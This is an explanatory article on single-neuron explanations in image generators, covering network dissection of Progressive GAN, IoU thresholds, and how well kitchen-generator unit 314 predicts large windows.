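# How well a single unit predicts what an image generator draws, and what this says about single-neuron explanations

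## Units, generated images and the single-neuron explanation

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, sometimes along with a text prompt, into a picture. It contains thousands of small parts called units, each of which computes numbers that the next stage of the network uses. Some units become strongly active mainly when the finished picture will contain something people have a word for, such as a window, a tree or a door. A natural explanation for a picture of a tree is that the generator drew it because its tree unit was on. This is a single-neuron explanation, an account in which one unit stands for one concept.

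If single-neuron explanations were right, a person could predict what a network was about to do by reading one unit's activation, and could change what it did by changing that activation. But "the unit stands for trees" combines several claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Separating them requires a rough idea of how a generator works.

### From 512 random numbers to a kitchen

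Much of the early work on units in generators used Progressive GAN, a design from NVIDIA that Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real photographs. The discriminator's output is used to improve the generator, and the discriminator is no longer needed after training. Progressive GAN starts training on pictures of 4×4 pixels and gradually adds layers for finer detail. The generator never receives labels such as "window" or "tree".

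The trained generator turns 512 random numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning, into a picture, and the same numbers always give the same picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a version that imitates photographs of kitchens. It has 15 layers and produces colour pictures of 256×256 pixels.

The first layer turns the 512 numbers into 512 grids of 4×4 values. Each later layer computes new grids from the previous ones. After every second layer, the generator copies each value into a 2×2 block, which doubles the grids' width and height, and the next layers add detail. The sizes for the kitchen generator are listed below.

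| Layers | Size of each grid | Units in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) |

A unit is one channel of a layer, that is, whatever computes one of these grids. The grid itself is the unit's feature map, and each value in it is an activation. The highest value in the map for a given picture is the unit's peak activation. The fourteen inner layers hold 4,032 units between them. (In networks whose layers have no grid, such as many language models, a unit is a single neuron with a single activation.)

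To compute one activation in layer 5, the network takes 4,608 numbers, a 3×3 neighbourhood from each of the 512 maps in the layer below. It multiplies each number by a weight fixed in training, adds the results and a constant, and divides the total by five if it is negative. In the design of Karras and colleagues, the network then divides the activation by the typical size of all the activations at the same position, so the value measures the unit's strength relative to the rest of its layer there. A unit uses the same weights at every position, which is what "convolutional" means. Its feature map therefore roughly follows the layout of the final image. Each cell of a 16×16 map corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels, although later layers spread its influence somewhat beyond that patch.

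A concept is a visual category, such as window or tree, that people can name and that a segmentation network can mark in a picture. This network is separate from the image generator and assigns pixels to categories.

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most text-to-image systems that people use, so findings about Progressive GAN describe an older kind of generator. Progressive GAN is still a convenient place to start, because it generates an image in a single pass and an experimenter can stop partway, read a unit's activation, and then run the remaining layers.

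### Active before the picture exists

Most of the vocabulary for describing units comes from work on image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a label, whereas generators output an image. When a classifier unit becomes active on a photograph of an airplane, the airplane was in the photograph before the unit became active, so it is fair to call the unit a detector.

A unit in an image generator activates before the image exists, so it cannot be detecting an object in it. Bau and colleagues (2020) make this point with unit 381 in the kitchen generator, which is active where lamp shades will appear. Its activation is part of the computation that renders the lamp shade. The unit "predicts" lamp shades in the everyday sense that someone can read its activation partway through the computation and guess what the finished picture will show.

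This changes what the evidence can show. Whether a photograph shown to a classifier contains an airplane does not depend on the classifier. A generator's unit, however, is used to predict the content of an image that the same network produces, and the image must then be checked for the predicted object, such as a lamp shade. When there are thousands of images, a segmentation network does the checking, and it makes errors of its own.

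There is also a sense in which prediction comes free. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, the study that first took this method to generators, cut the network in two at a chosen layer. Write z for the random numbers, r for all the activations at that layer, and x for the picture. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r),

where h is the part of the network before the cut and f the part after it. Everything in the picture comes from r. A person who knew all of r could forecast every lamp shade without error, just by running f. So it is no discovery that a layer carries information about lamp shades, since it must. The open question, as the same paper puts it, is how the layer encodes that information. Layer 5 of the kitchen generator holds 131,072 activations for each picture, and any one unit contributes 256 of them. A single-neuron explanation bets that those 256 carry most of what matters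 for some concept.

If a unit is active whenever lamp shades appear, the lamp shades cannot have activated it, because the generator computes the unit before the image. But the unit may not cause the lamp shades either. The unit, the other units in its layer and the image all depend on the same z, so the other units might produce the lamp shades while this unit's activity is only correlated with theirs.

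### Three claims about a tree unit

Suppose a generator makes pictures of churches and churchyards, and one of its units, A, is active in every picture that has trees and in no others. This example is invented to make the logic easy to see, and no real unit is this consistent. Someone who calls A "the tree unit" might mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that unit A predicts trees, meaning that knowing its activation helps forecast them. A stronger claim is that A causes trees. If an experimenter changes A, keeps every other unit in the layer fixed and lets the remaining layers run, the amount of tree in the picture changes. The strongest claim is that A alone accounts for trees, so its activation determines whether they appear, whatever the other units in the layer are doing.

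Suppose unit A predicts trees perfectly, but the later layers draw trees wherever a different unit, B, is high, and use A only to put a greenish light on the church wall beside them. A and B are high together because both come from the same random numbers. Forcing A to zero turns the wall grey but leaves the trees in place, so A does not cause the trees it predicts. Showing this requires an intervention, because A and B always vary together when the network runs normally, and no record of activations and pictures, however long, would separate their effects. Bau and colleagues (2018) say they intervene because a unit can correlate highly with an object in the output without producing it.

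In a modified version of the example, the area of tree in the picture is proportional to A + B + C, three units that are usually about equally active. Forcing A to zero then removes about a third of the tree area. A is therefore a cause of the trees, but an explanation that named only A would leave out B and C, which together account for the other two thirds.

A large effect from forcing a unit to zero does not establish a single-neuron explanation either. If the later layers draw trees only where units A and B are both high, forcing A to zero removes every tree, the largest effect possible, even though A cannot produce a tree without B.

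The three claims are increasingly ambitious, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A unit that alone accounts for trees must also cause and predict them, but a unit that causes trees need not predict them well. For example, it might add a tree whenever it is on, but be on in only one churchyard image out of fifty, while other units draw the trees in the rest. Knowing that the unit was off would then tell an observer almost nothing about whether an image contained trees. Prediction and causation therefore need separate tests, and a poor score on one does not automatically rule out the other.

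### Grandmother cells and object detectors

Neuroscientists argued about these claims long before image generators existed. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic units", neurons that fire only for a particular object or category. At about the same time Jerome Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told his students a story that gave the idea its lasting name, the "grandmother cell". In the story a neurosurgeon finds several thousand brain cells that respond only to a mother, in any view or likeness. He removes them all, the patient loses the concept of a mother, and the surgeon moves on to cells for grandmothers. *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines a grandmother cell as a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a highly complex, specific and meaningful stimulus, and contrasts it with the rival view that a pattern of firing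 across many neurons represents such a stimulus. Although the story was a joke, Lettvin's surgeon went beyond correlation by removing the cells, and he had to remove thousands of them.

Some versions of the idea are stricter. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that a unit code for one familiar thing and not contribute directly to representing anything else. Unit A would fail this condition if it also produced the moss on the gravestones, even if it alone accounted for trees.

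The best-known evidence came from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. One neuron responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and the press quickly called it a grandmother cell. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the same neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Neurons in this part of the brain respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, which interprets this as a sign that a small group of cells encodes each concept, with one cell per concept as the extreme case.

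All of this concerns prediction, not causation. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) suggests that grandmother cells have no causal power, because there are no reported cases of people losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. This counts against the idea that recognition depends on a single cell. It is weaker evidence against a group of cells that each contribute, since the loss of one might go unnoticed.

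The idea became easier to test when it was applied to artificial networks, because an experimenter can read and alter every unit. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a classifier that had learned to sort 2.4 million images into 205 kinds of scene without any labels for objects. They showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. Many units matched objects, but not one to one. In a late layer of 256 units, 15 matched buildings, 6 each matched a particular type of lamp, and 115 matched no object.

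In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a single unit in a text-generating network that tracked whether a product review was favourable. Fixing the unit's value changed the tone of newly generated reviews. *GAN Dissection* (2018) asked whether an image generator has internal variables for doors and trees, and whether those variables cause the objects or merely correlate with them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) questioned whether units in classifiers should be called "object detectors".

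Bau and colleagues (2020) matched unit 314 of the kitchen generator to parts of windows, then tested it as a predictor of large windows. This makes it a good example for asking how well a unit's activation predicts the picture, whether the unit helps produce what it predicts, and how much units left out of the explanation contribute. The same questions apply to similar units.

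## Finding the unit that matches a concept

Layer 5 of the kitchen generator has 512 unlabeled units. To find the ones related to windows, Bau and colleagues (2020) compare where each unit is highly active with where windows appear in the generated images. They repeat this for a long list of concepts and label each unit with the concept it matches best, a procedure they call dissection.

*Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) describes the first version of the method, which Bau and four colleagues published in 2017 for classifiers. They fed each classifier more than 60,000 images in which people had marked over 1,000 concepts, and recorded where in each image each unit became active. Nobody has marked the concepts in a generator's pictures, so a segmentation network has to mark them.

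### From a feature map to a label

For one unit and one concept, dissection takes five steps.

1. Feed the generator many sets of random numbers, and keep each picture together with the unit's feature map.
2. Run the segmentation network on each picture to get a yes or no for every pixel: does it belong to the concept?
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the picture.
4. Choose a threshold, and count a pixel as active if the enlarged map exceeds the threshold there.
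5. Over all the pictures together, count the pixels that are both active and marked with the concept, and divide by the number that are active, marked or both.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU, of unit u and concept c:

IoU(u, c) = P(active for u **and** marked c) / P(active for u **or** marked c)

Here P is a share of all pixels in all pictures. Suppose a unit is active on 4 pixels, a window covers 6, and the two regions share 3. Together they cover 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 pixels, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43. Three quarters of the active pixels lie on the window, but the IoU is much lower because the unit is inactive on half of the window. The IoU is 1 only when the two regions coincide exactly.

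The enlargement in step 3 limits how exact the fit can be. Bau and colleagues stretch the 16×16 maps of layer 5 to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the four nearest grid values, weighted toward the nearer ones. The active regions are therefore smooth patches that can cover a window fairly well but cannot trace the leg of a stool.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeat the calculation for roughly 1,800 concepts: 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts of objects, 25 materials and 11 colours. For each kind of object, they count the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box that encloses it as four separate parts, and these halves make up most of the 1,452. A unit that matches "parts of windows" may therefore only match the upper halves of windows.

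Each unit then takes the name of its highest-scoring concept. A unit may match several concepts, but its name includes only the top one. One of the 1,800 candidates always scores highest, even for a unit that matches none of them well, so Bau and colleagues ignore any match with an IoU of 4% or less. Whether this cutoff is as low as it looks depends on how they set the threshold in step 4.

### Two ways to set the threshold

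In the 2020 study, each unit has one threshold, set so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 1% of positions across all pictures. Every unit is therefore active over the same total area, whichever concept it is compared with.

This puts a ceiling on the IoU. Let q be the share of all pixels that the concept covers, and suppose that q is at least 1%. The region shared by unit and concept cannot be larger than the active region, which is 1% of pixels, and the two regions together cannot be smaller than the concept. So

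IoU ≤ 0.01 / q.

A concept that covers 10% of pixels cannot score above 0.10, even if every active pixel lies on it. If a concept covers a fraction q of pixels and q is less than 0.01, the highest possible score is q / 0.01. The same arithmetic gives the score of a randomly active unit and the precision a unit needs to reach 0.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU of a unit active at random | Share of active pixels that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
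|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 42% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 100% |

The 4% cut-off is stricter than it looks. For every concept in the table, at least four times as many of the unit's active pixels must fall on the concept as would by chance. If a concept covers more than a quarter of all pixels, no unit can pass. This may be why a chart in Bau's thesis of one kitchen generator has units for the top and bottom halves of cabinets but none for whole cabinets or walls.

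The ceiling also gives parts an advantage over wholes, which matters for unit 314 and its label of "window parts". In an invented example, windows cover 4% of pixels and their upper halves cover 2%. A unit is active on 1% of pixels, all of them on windows and 70% of them in the upper half. Its IoU is 0.25 with "window" and 0.7 / (1 + 2 − 0.7), or 0.30, with "top of window". The unit gets the narrower label even though 30% of its active area is in the lower half. A part label is therefore weak evidence that a unit specialises in that part. The threshold cannot be the only reason for part labels, though, because with the same threshold and concepts, the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object and only 22 parts.

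Bau and colleagues (2018) had used a different rule. They chose a separate threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept, namely the value of t that maximises

I(active; marked) / H(active, marked).

H is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about two yes-or-no answers for a random pixel: whether it is active and whether it is marked as part of the concept. I is the mutual information, or how much learning one answer reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio I/H is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The threshold was chosen on a separate set of pictures to avoid tuning it to the test data.

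In the earlier case of 4 active pixels, the ratio is about 0.13 if the whole picture has 25 pixels. If the threshold is lowered until 7 pixels are active, 5 of them on the window, the ratio rises to 0.25, so the 2018 rule prefers the lower threshold. The IoU also rises, from 0.43 to 5/8, or 0.63, even though the unit and the picture are the same.

Under this rule, a unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator reached an IoU of 0.34 with tables, measured over 1,000 pictures. The tables in its most strongly activating pictures differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not seem to track a single pattern of pixels. If the active region and the tables cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each region lies inside the other. The 1% rule would allow a score that high only if tables covered less than 3% of all pixels, which is hard to believe of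 pictures of dining rooms. The unit that Bau and colleagues present in 2020 as the scene classifier's airplane detector has an IoU of 0.09, but the two scores come from different rules, so the difference is very weak evidence about which unit is the better match.

The 2018 cut-off is also easier to pass for large concepts. Bau and colleagues counted a match when the IoU was above 0.05 and the unit and the segmentation agreed on more than 75% of pixels. If a unit's region and a concept each covered a random tenth of all pixels, chosen independently, they would pass both tests, with an IoU of 0.053 and agreement on 82% of pixels. This case is artificial, but it shows that a score just above the cut-off is weak evidence that a unit matches a concept.

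The thesis's best control for chance matches comes from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Bau replaced the units of its fifth layer with random mixtures of the same units. The mixtures carry exactly the same information, so they should match as many concepts as the original units if all directions in the layer match concepts equally well. With an IoU cut-off of 0.04 and a stricter activation threshold (the top 0.5%), the original units matched 72 different concepts and the mixtures matched 18, of which 10 were textures. Individual units in that classifier therefore match more concepts than chance would produce. But since the mixtures still matched 18, some labels in any dissection are probably due to chance.

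Bau also reports that changing the IoU cut-off affects how many units count as matches but hardly affects which networks have more. So comparisons between networks, or between layers, are more reliable than any single count.

### Which layer to look in

In a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found that units in different layers matched different kinds of concepts. The first layer had almost no matches, except for two units that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts of objects, with the greatest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

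The first layer probably does poorly because it spreads the information about each object over many units, so no single unit matches the object closely. Like every layer, it must still carry all the information about the image. Its coarse grid, in which each of the 4×4 cells covers a patch of 64×64 pixels, may explain a little of the poor result. It can't explain much, because the dining-table unit has a grid of only 8×8, as does a living-room unit that reached 0.29 with sofas. Near the output, the generator is working out pixels, and its layers represent a window as a collection of edges and colours.

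In the scene classifier, by contrast, the variety of objects is greatest in the last convolutional layer, next to the scene prediction. A generator starts with random numbers and ends with pixels, so its middle layers are the most likely place for objects.

Bau and colleagues found the most distinct objects and parts in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, which is why so much of the evidence about kitchens comes from that layer. They describe it as having 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. Taken literally, that is 67 labelled units out of 512, or about 13%.

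The published 19 and 41 may be counts of concepts rather than units. In the same passage, concepts such as "oven" and "chair" each match many units, which is hard to fit into 19 object units. The chart in Bau's thesis, also of a kitchen generator, lists 14 objects and 33 parts, and its vertical axis, the number of units per concept, runs up to 18. If the published 19 and 41 also count concepts, more than 67 units have labels. Either way, parts outnumber whole objects in this layer by about two to one.

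The counts also depend on the generator's training. Karras and colleagues built several variants of Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures led units in layer 4 to match over 40% more distinct concepts. Rescaling activations at each position raised the number of matching units by 19%. In a bedroom generator, more units came to match objects as training went on.

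Choosing the layer with the most matches makes sense for finding a window unit, but it also tests single-neuron explanations where they are most likely to work. A good window unit in layer 5 does not imply that there is one in layer 2 or layer 12, and the generator also uses those layers to draw every window.

### How labels go wrong

Bau and colleagues (2018) compared their labels with people's judgements of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. They showed online workers the pictures that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked them to describe those regions in one or two words. Workers gave 5 to 9 answers for each unit, 3,728 in all.

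For 201 of the units, at least half of the workers gave the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The other 311, about 61% of the layer, had no agreed description, even though this is one of the layers where objects are most varied.

Dissection gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 to 154 of the 201 units, and in 104 cases the label matched the workers' word. Bau and colleagues describe most of the other differences as slight shifts in specificity, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", "painting" for "picture" and "curtain" for "window". The last difference matters to anyone looking for a window unit. Curtains hang beside windows and often cover them, so the two regions overlap, but a unit that matches the curtain would be the wrong one to study.

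In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate, or about 97%. This excludes the 47 units for which people agreed on a word but dissection gave no confident label. Out of all 201 units, dissection found an acceptable label for 149, or 74%. The 2017 check on a classifier gave a similar figure for the fifth layer, where raters found the method's labels descriptive for 71% of the units that people could interpret, but only 37% for the first layer. The 154 labels also exclude any that dissection may have given to the 311 units without an agreed word, where false labels would be most likely.

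Dissection may not have been wrong about the five rejected labels. For one unit, the 20 most strongly activating pictures mostly have sofas in the highlighted regions, so the workers called it a sofa unit. Dissection used 1,000 pictures, and over that larger sample the unit was active mostly on ceilings. Bau and colleagues count this as a failure of the method because the workers rated dissection's label inaccurate, but the workers had seen only the extreme cases. The unit would predict sofas well when its activation was near its maximum, but badly at the ordinary levels that make up most of its active area. Papers usually introduce a unit by showing its top pictures, which cannot reveal this difference.

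Some of the 47 labels are missing simply because the concept was not on the list. One unit in the living-room generator is consistently active on white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, as in a letterboxed film. People recognise the pattern at once, but the segmentation network has no category for it. A low IoU with every available concept may therefore mean that the unit matches a simple concept missing from the list.

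The segmentation network is only roughly accurate, even for concepts on the list. Bau and colleagues used a network trained on scene photographs that people had labeled, and they report that its IoU averaged 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for whole objects. Even a unit that was active exactly where a person would mark an object would therefore average an IoU of only about 0.23 with the network's segmentation. Common objects probably score above this average, which weights rare and common categories equally. Still, part of the gap between the table unit's IoU of 0.34 and a perfect 1 could be due to the segmentation network's errors rather than the unit's.

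Random errors of this sort mostly lower the scores of good units. Consistent errors can do more harm because they can give a unit the wrong name. If the segmentation network regularly labeled framed pictures as windows, a unit that was active on framed pictures would have a fairly high IoU with "window".

The risk grows when the generated pictures do not look like photographs. In a bedroom generator of another design, WGAN-GP, Bau and colleagues found units labeled "sky", "ground" and "building" because the pictures were so distorted that the segmentation network mislabeled them. To filter out such units, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far one set of images differs statistically from another. They scored each unit by generating 200,000 pictures and comparing the 10,000 that activated it most with 50,000 real photographs. A high FID means the unit is most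 active in unrealistic pictures. After they dropped units with an FID of 55 or more, the spurious concepts disappeared from the generator's list.

The cut-off of 55 suited that generator, and another generator would need its own. The measure is also only a rough guide to which units are associated with visible flaws. Bau and colleagues found that, in one generator, only 10 of the 20 units with the worst FID were among the 20 that people had picked for visible flaws.

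Progressive GAN's kitchens look much more like photographs, so such confusions should be rarer. But unit 314's label came from a segmentation network, and Bau and colleagues also used a segmentation network to identify pictures with large windows when they tested how well the unit predicts them. If the network misclassifies the same things as windows both times, the unit will look like a better predictor of windows than it is.

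## Scoring one unit as a classifier of generated images

An IoU measures how well a unit's active regions line up with windows across many pictures, but not the chance that the unit correctly predicts whether a given picture will have a large window. In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured that chance by treating unit 314 as a simple classifier. The classifier predicts a large window in the finished kitchen if the unit's peak activation exceeds a threshold, and no large window otherwise.

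### 1,600 kitchens

Bau and colleagues plotted the unit's peak activation for 800 generated kitchens with windows covering more than 5% of the picture and 800 without such windows. The segmentation network sorted the pictures into these groups. In a 256×256-pixel picture, 5% is the area of a square about 57 pixels wide, or about 13 of the 256 cells in the unit's feature map.

On average, the unit was more active in the first group, and a threshold of 8.03 gave an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This accuracy probably comes from the 1,600 plotted pictures, though the paper does not say so outright. If it does, the prediction was right for 1,251 of them and wrong for 349.

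A fresh set of 1,600 pictures would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.782 × 0.218 / 1,600), or about one percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 76% to 80%. This sampling error is small and matters less than how Bau and colleagues set up the test.

The score ignores where in the picture the unit activates. A picture with a large window on the left counts as a success even if the unit peaks over a cupboard on the right. IoU would penalise that picture because it measures how much the unit's active region overlaps the window.

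The second group includes kitchens with small windows as well as kitchens with none. If a window covers 4% of the picture and the unit is strongly active on it, this counts as an error. Some of the 349 errors may be of this kind. Pictures close to the 5% line are hard for any method to classify, since a few hundred pixels decide which group they fall into.

Mistakes by the segmentation network can raise or lower the score. If 5% of the pictures in each group belong in the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the unit, a unit with a true accuracy of 81% would score 78%. Mistakes that the unit shares with the network would raise the score instead. Only people checking the pictures by eye could tell which effect is larger.

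### Misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure adds together two kinds of error. A miss is a picture with a large window in which the unit stays below the threshold. A false alarm is a picture without a large window in which the unit goes above it. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of window pictures above the threshold + share of other pictures below it)

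Because the two groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate must therefore add up to 43.6 percentage points, twice the error rate of 21.8%. The paper does not report the two rates separately.

How the errors divide between missed windows and false positives makes a large difference when large windows are less common than in the test. Bau and colleagues built their sample so that half of the pictures had large windows, and they do not say how often the generator draws one without this selection. Suppose the true share is 10% and both error rates are 21.8%. Out of 1,000 kitchens, 100 would have large windows, and the unit would be above the threshold in 78 of those and in 196 of the other 900. Only 78 of the 274 positive predictions would be right, or about 28%. Always predicting "no large window" would be right 90% of the time,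 against 78% for the unit.

The unit is still informative in this example. The chance of a large window is 10% overall, 28% when the unit is above the threshold, and 3% when it is below. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because large windows are rare, so always predicting that there is no large window is already right 90% of the time.

The table keeps the assumed 10% and divides the 349 errors in four different ways.

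| Misses (of 800) | False alarms (of 800) | Share of positive predictions that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 20% | 61% |
| 174 | 175 | 28% | 78% |
| 280 | 69 | 46% | 89% |
| 349 | 0 | 100% | 96% |

All four rows have a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, but four out of five positive predictions are wrong in the first row and none are wrong in the last. In the last row, the unit also beats the 90% accuracy of always giving the same answer, which requires a false-alarm rate below about 7%.

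Bau and colleagues report that the generator can often draw large windows without activating unit 314, and they show two such kitchens. Misses are therefore common, which makes the first row implausible, but this evidence doesn't establish how many false alarms there are.

Half the pictures in the balanced sample have a large window, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given picture has one. Knowing whether unit 314's peak activation is above 8.03 removes between 24% and 36% of that uncertainty. The reduction is smallest when misses and false alarms are equally common and largest when all the errors are of one kind. This calculation uses only whether the activation is above the threshold, and knowing its exact value could remove more.

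### Unit 150 and the airplanes

The same paper includes a companion test on its scene classifier, VGG-16, which was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of those scenes relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Pictures of them do not always show an airplane, and "airplane" is not a label in the training data. Dissection nevertheless matched unit 150 in the last convolutional layer to airplanes.

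Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). Classifying images as airplanes when the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

The word "balanced" matters here because airplanes are rare. If the classes are about equal in size, airplanes make up 0.2% of the photographs, so always answering "no airplane" is right 99.8% of the time. If both error rates are 14.4%, only about one in 85 photographs above the threshold is labelled as an airplane. A unit can therefore separate two groups well and still be nearly useless for finding rare examples in a large collection.

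The airplane test is less vulnerable to some of the problems with the window test. Dissection named the unit using a segmentation network on scene photographs, but ImageNet's labels come from a different source, so the unit's name and the test's labels are less likely to share the same errors. The test's photographs and classes also differ from those on which the network was trained. However, ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so if the unit responds to an airplane in the background of a photograph labelled as something else, the response counts as a false alarm.

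The gap between 85.6% and 78.2% is too large to be sampling error, but it is weak evidence that units in classifiers predict better than units in generators, because the airplane test is probably easier. An ImageNet photograph usually focuses on one main object, so an airplane tends to be prominent. The photographs without airplanes can show anything from the other 998 classes, while the window test uses only kitchens, and some of the "no large window" kitchens have small windows. The two thresholds also cannot be compared, since each network has its own scale of activations.

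### How the threshold and the unit were chosen

Bau and colleagues do not say how they chose 8.03 or 23.4, or whether they measured accuracy on different images from the ones they used to choose these values. They did use separate images to find which units matter most for recognising ski resorts. They ranked the units on training photographs, then used held-out photographs to measure the effect of removing them.

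The precaution matters because the threshold that does best on one set of pictures partly fits the accidents of that set. If three windowless kitchens happen to have peaks of 7.9, 7.95 and 8.0, the best threshold will sit just above 8.0, but the next thousand kitchens will have different peaks.

Choosing the threshold on the same 1,600 pictures used to test it should inflate the accuracy only slightly, because only one number is fitted to many pictures. If the peak activations in the two groups follow bell curves about as far apart as the result suggests, the inflation averages less than one percentage point. So even if Bau and colleagues did this, the accuracy on new pictures would probably be 77% or more.

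Choosing the unit as well as the threshold makes a high result by chance more likely, because layer 5 has 512 units. But if none of them had anything to do with windows, the best result from trying every threshold on every unit would be about 55%, so chance cannot explain the 78.2%.

Choosing a unit by its score on the test pictures could add a little to a truly good unit's score. The chart in Bau's thesis shows that a layer of a kitchen generator has units matched to whole windows and to their top, bottom, left and right parts, so there are at least five candidates. If five units were equally good and someone reported whichever scored highest on the test pictures, its score would be about one point too high.

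The naming of the units, at least, followed a fixed rule. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020), the project page by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, provides the code, models and data to reproduce the results. One of its scripts, *dissect_all.sh*, applies the same 1% rule and IoU cut-off to 14 layers of four generators, which draw kitchens, churches, bedrooms and living rooms. Nobody had to adjust these settings to identify unit 314 as a window unit. Anyone could use the same models to generate new kitchens and test whether 8.03 still works.

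A rerun of unit 314 could not show how typical the unit is. Bau and colleagues present it as an example of a window unit, and the paper gives no accuracies for the other window units or for units matched to ovens and chairs. The 78.2% accuracy therefore applies only to one selected unit. The average labelled unit could well do worse, and another window unit could do better.

### Two density curves and their overlap

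Bau and colleagues also drew a density curve for each group, which shows how common each level of peak activation is. The usual way to draw one is a kernel density estimate. It replaces every measured value with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. For n pictures with peak activations a₁ to aₙ, the height of the curve at activation a is

p(a) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((a − aᵢ) / h),

where K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and h is its width. The area under each curve is 1, so the curves can be compared even when the groups differ in size.

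Call the curve for kitchens with large windows p₁ and the curve for the others p₀. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(a), p₀(a)) da

The overlap is 0 if no activation level occurs in both groups, and 1 if the curves are identical. It also limits how accurate any prediction from the peak activation can be.

An invented example with only three activation levels shows why. Each row gives the percentage of a group at that level.

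| Peak activation | With large windows | Without | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 10% |

At each level, the best prediction is the group with the larger percentage, which is "no large window" at the low level and "large window" at the other two. The errors are the percentages in the last column, which add up to an overlap of 0.50. Each group counts for half of the balanced accuracy, so the error is half the overlap, or 25%, and the best balanced accuracy is 75%.

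The same reasoning works for smooth curves. The best rule picks the taller curve at every activation level and earns half its height, so its balanced accuracy is ½ ∫ max(p₁, p₀) da. At every level the taller and the shorter curve together equal p₁ + p₀, which has a total area of 2. Therefore

best balanced accuracy = ½ × (2 − overlap) = 1 − overlap / 2.

Because no threshold can do better than the best rule, a balanced accuracy of 78.2% implies an overlap of at most 2 × 0.218, or about 0.44, and 85.6% implies at most about 0.29. The overlap is smaller than this if 8.03 is not the best threshold. It is also smaller if the curves cross more than once, because a single threshold cannot then pick the taller curve everywhere. That could happen if the peaks of window pictures were more widely spread than those of the others. Very low peaks would then also indicate a window, and a single threshold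 would misclassify window pictures with such peaks.

### From accuracy to AUC

Overlap and accuracy both depend on sorting pictures into two piles. The AUC avoids choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random kitchen with a large window has a higher peak activation than a random kitchen without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve in question plots the share of window pictures above the threshold against the share of other pictures above it, as the threshold moves.)

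Bau and colleagues do not report an AUC for unit 314, but an assumption about the shape of the density curves gives an estimate. Suppose both are bell curves with the same spread, that their centres are d standard deviations apart, and that the threshold is halfway between them. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value,

accuracy = Φ(d / 2) and AUC = Φ(d / √2).

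An accuracy of 78.2% requires d / 2 to be about 0.78, so the centres are about 1.56 standard deviations apart and the AUC is about 0.86. The same calculation for the airplane unit gives a separation of 2.1 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.93.

Under the weaker assumption that a higher peak is always stronger evidence of a large window, and that 8.03 is the best threshold, the AUC of unit 314 must lie between 0.78 and 0.90. The estimate of 0.86 falls inside this range, but the accuracy figure alone cannot narrow the range.

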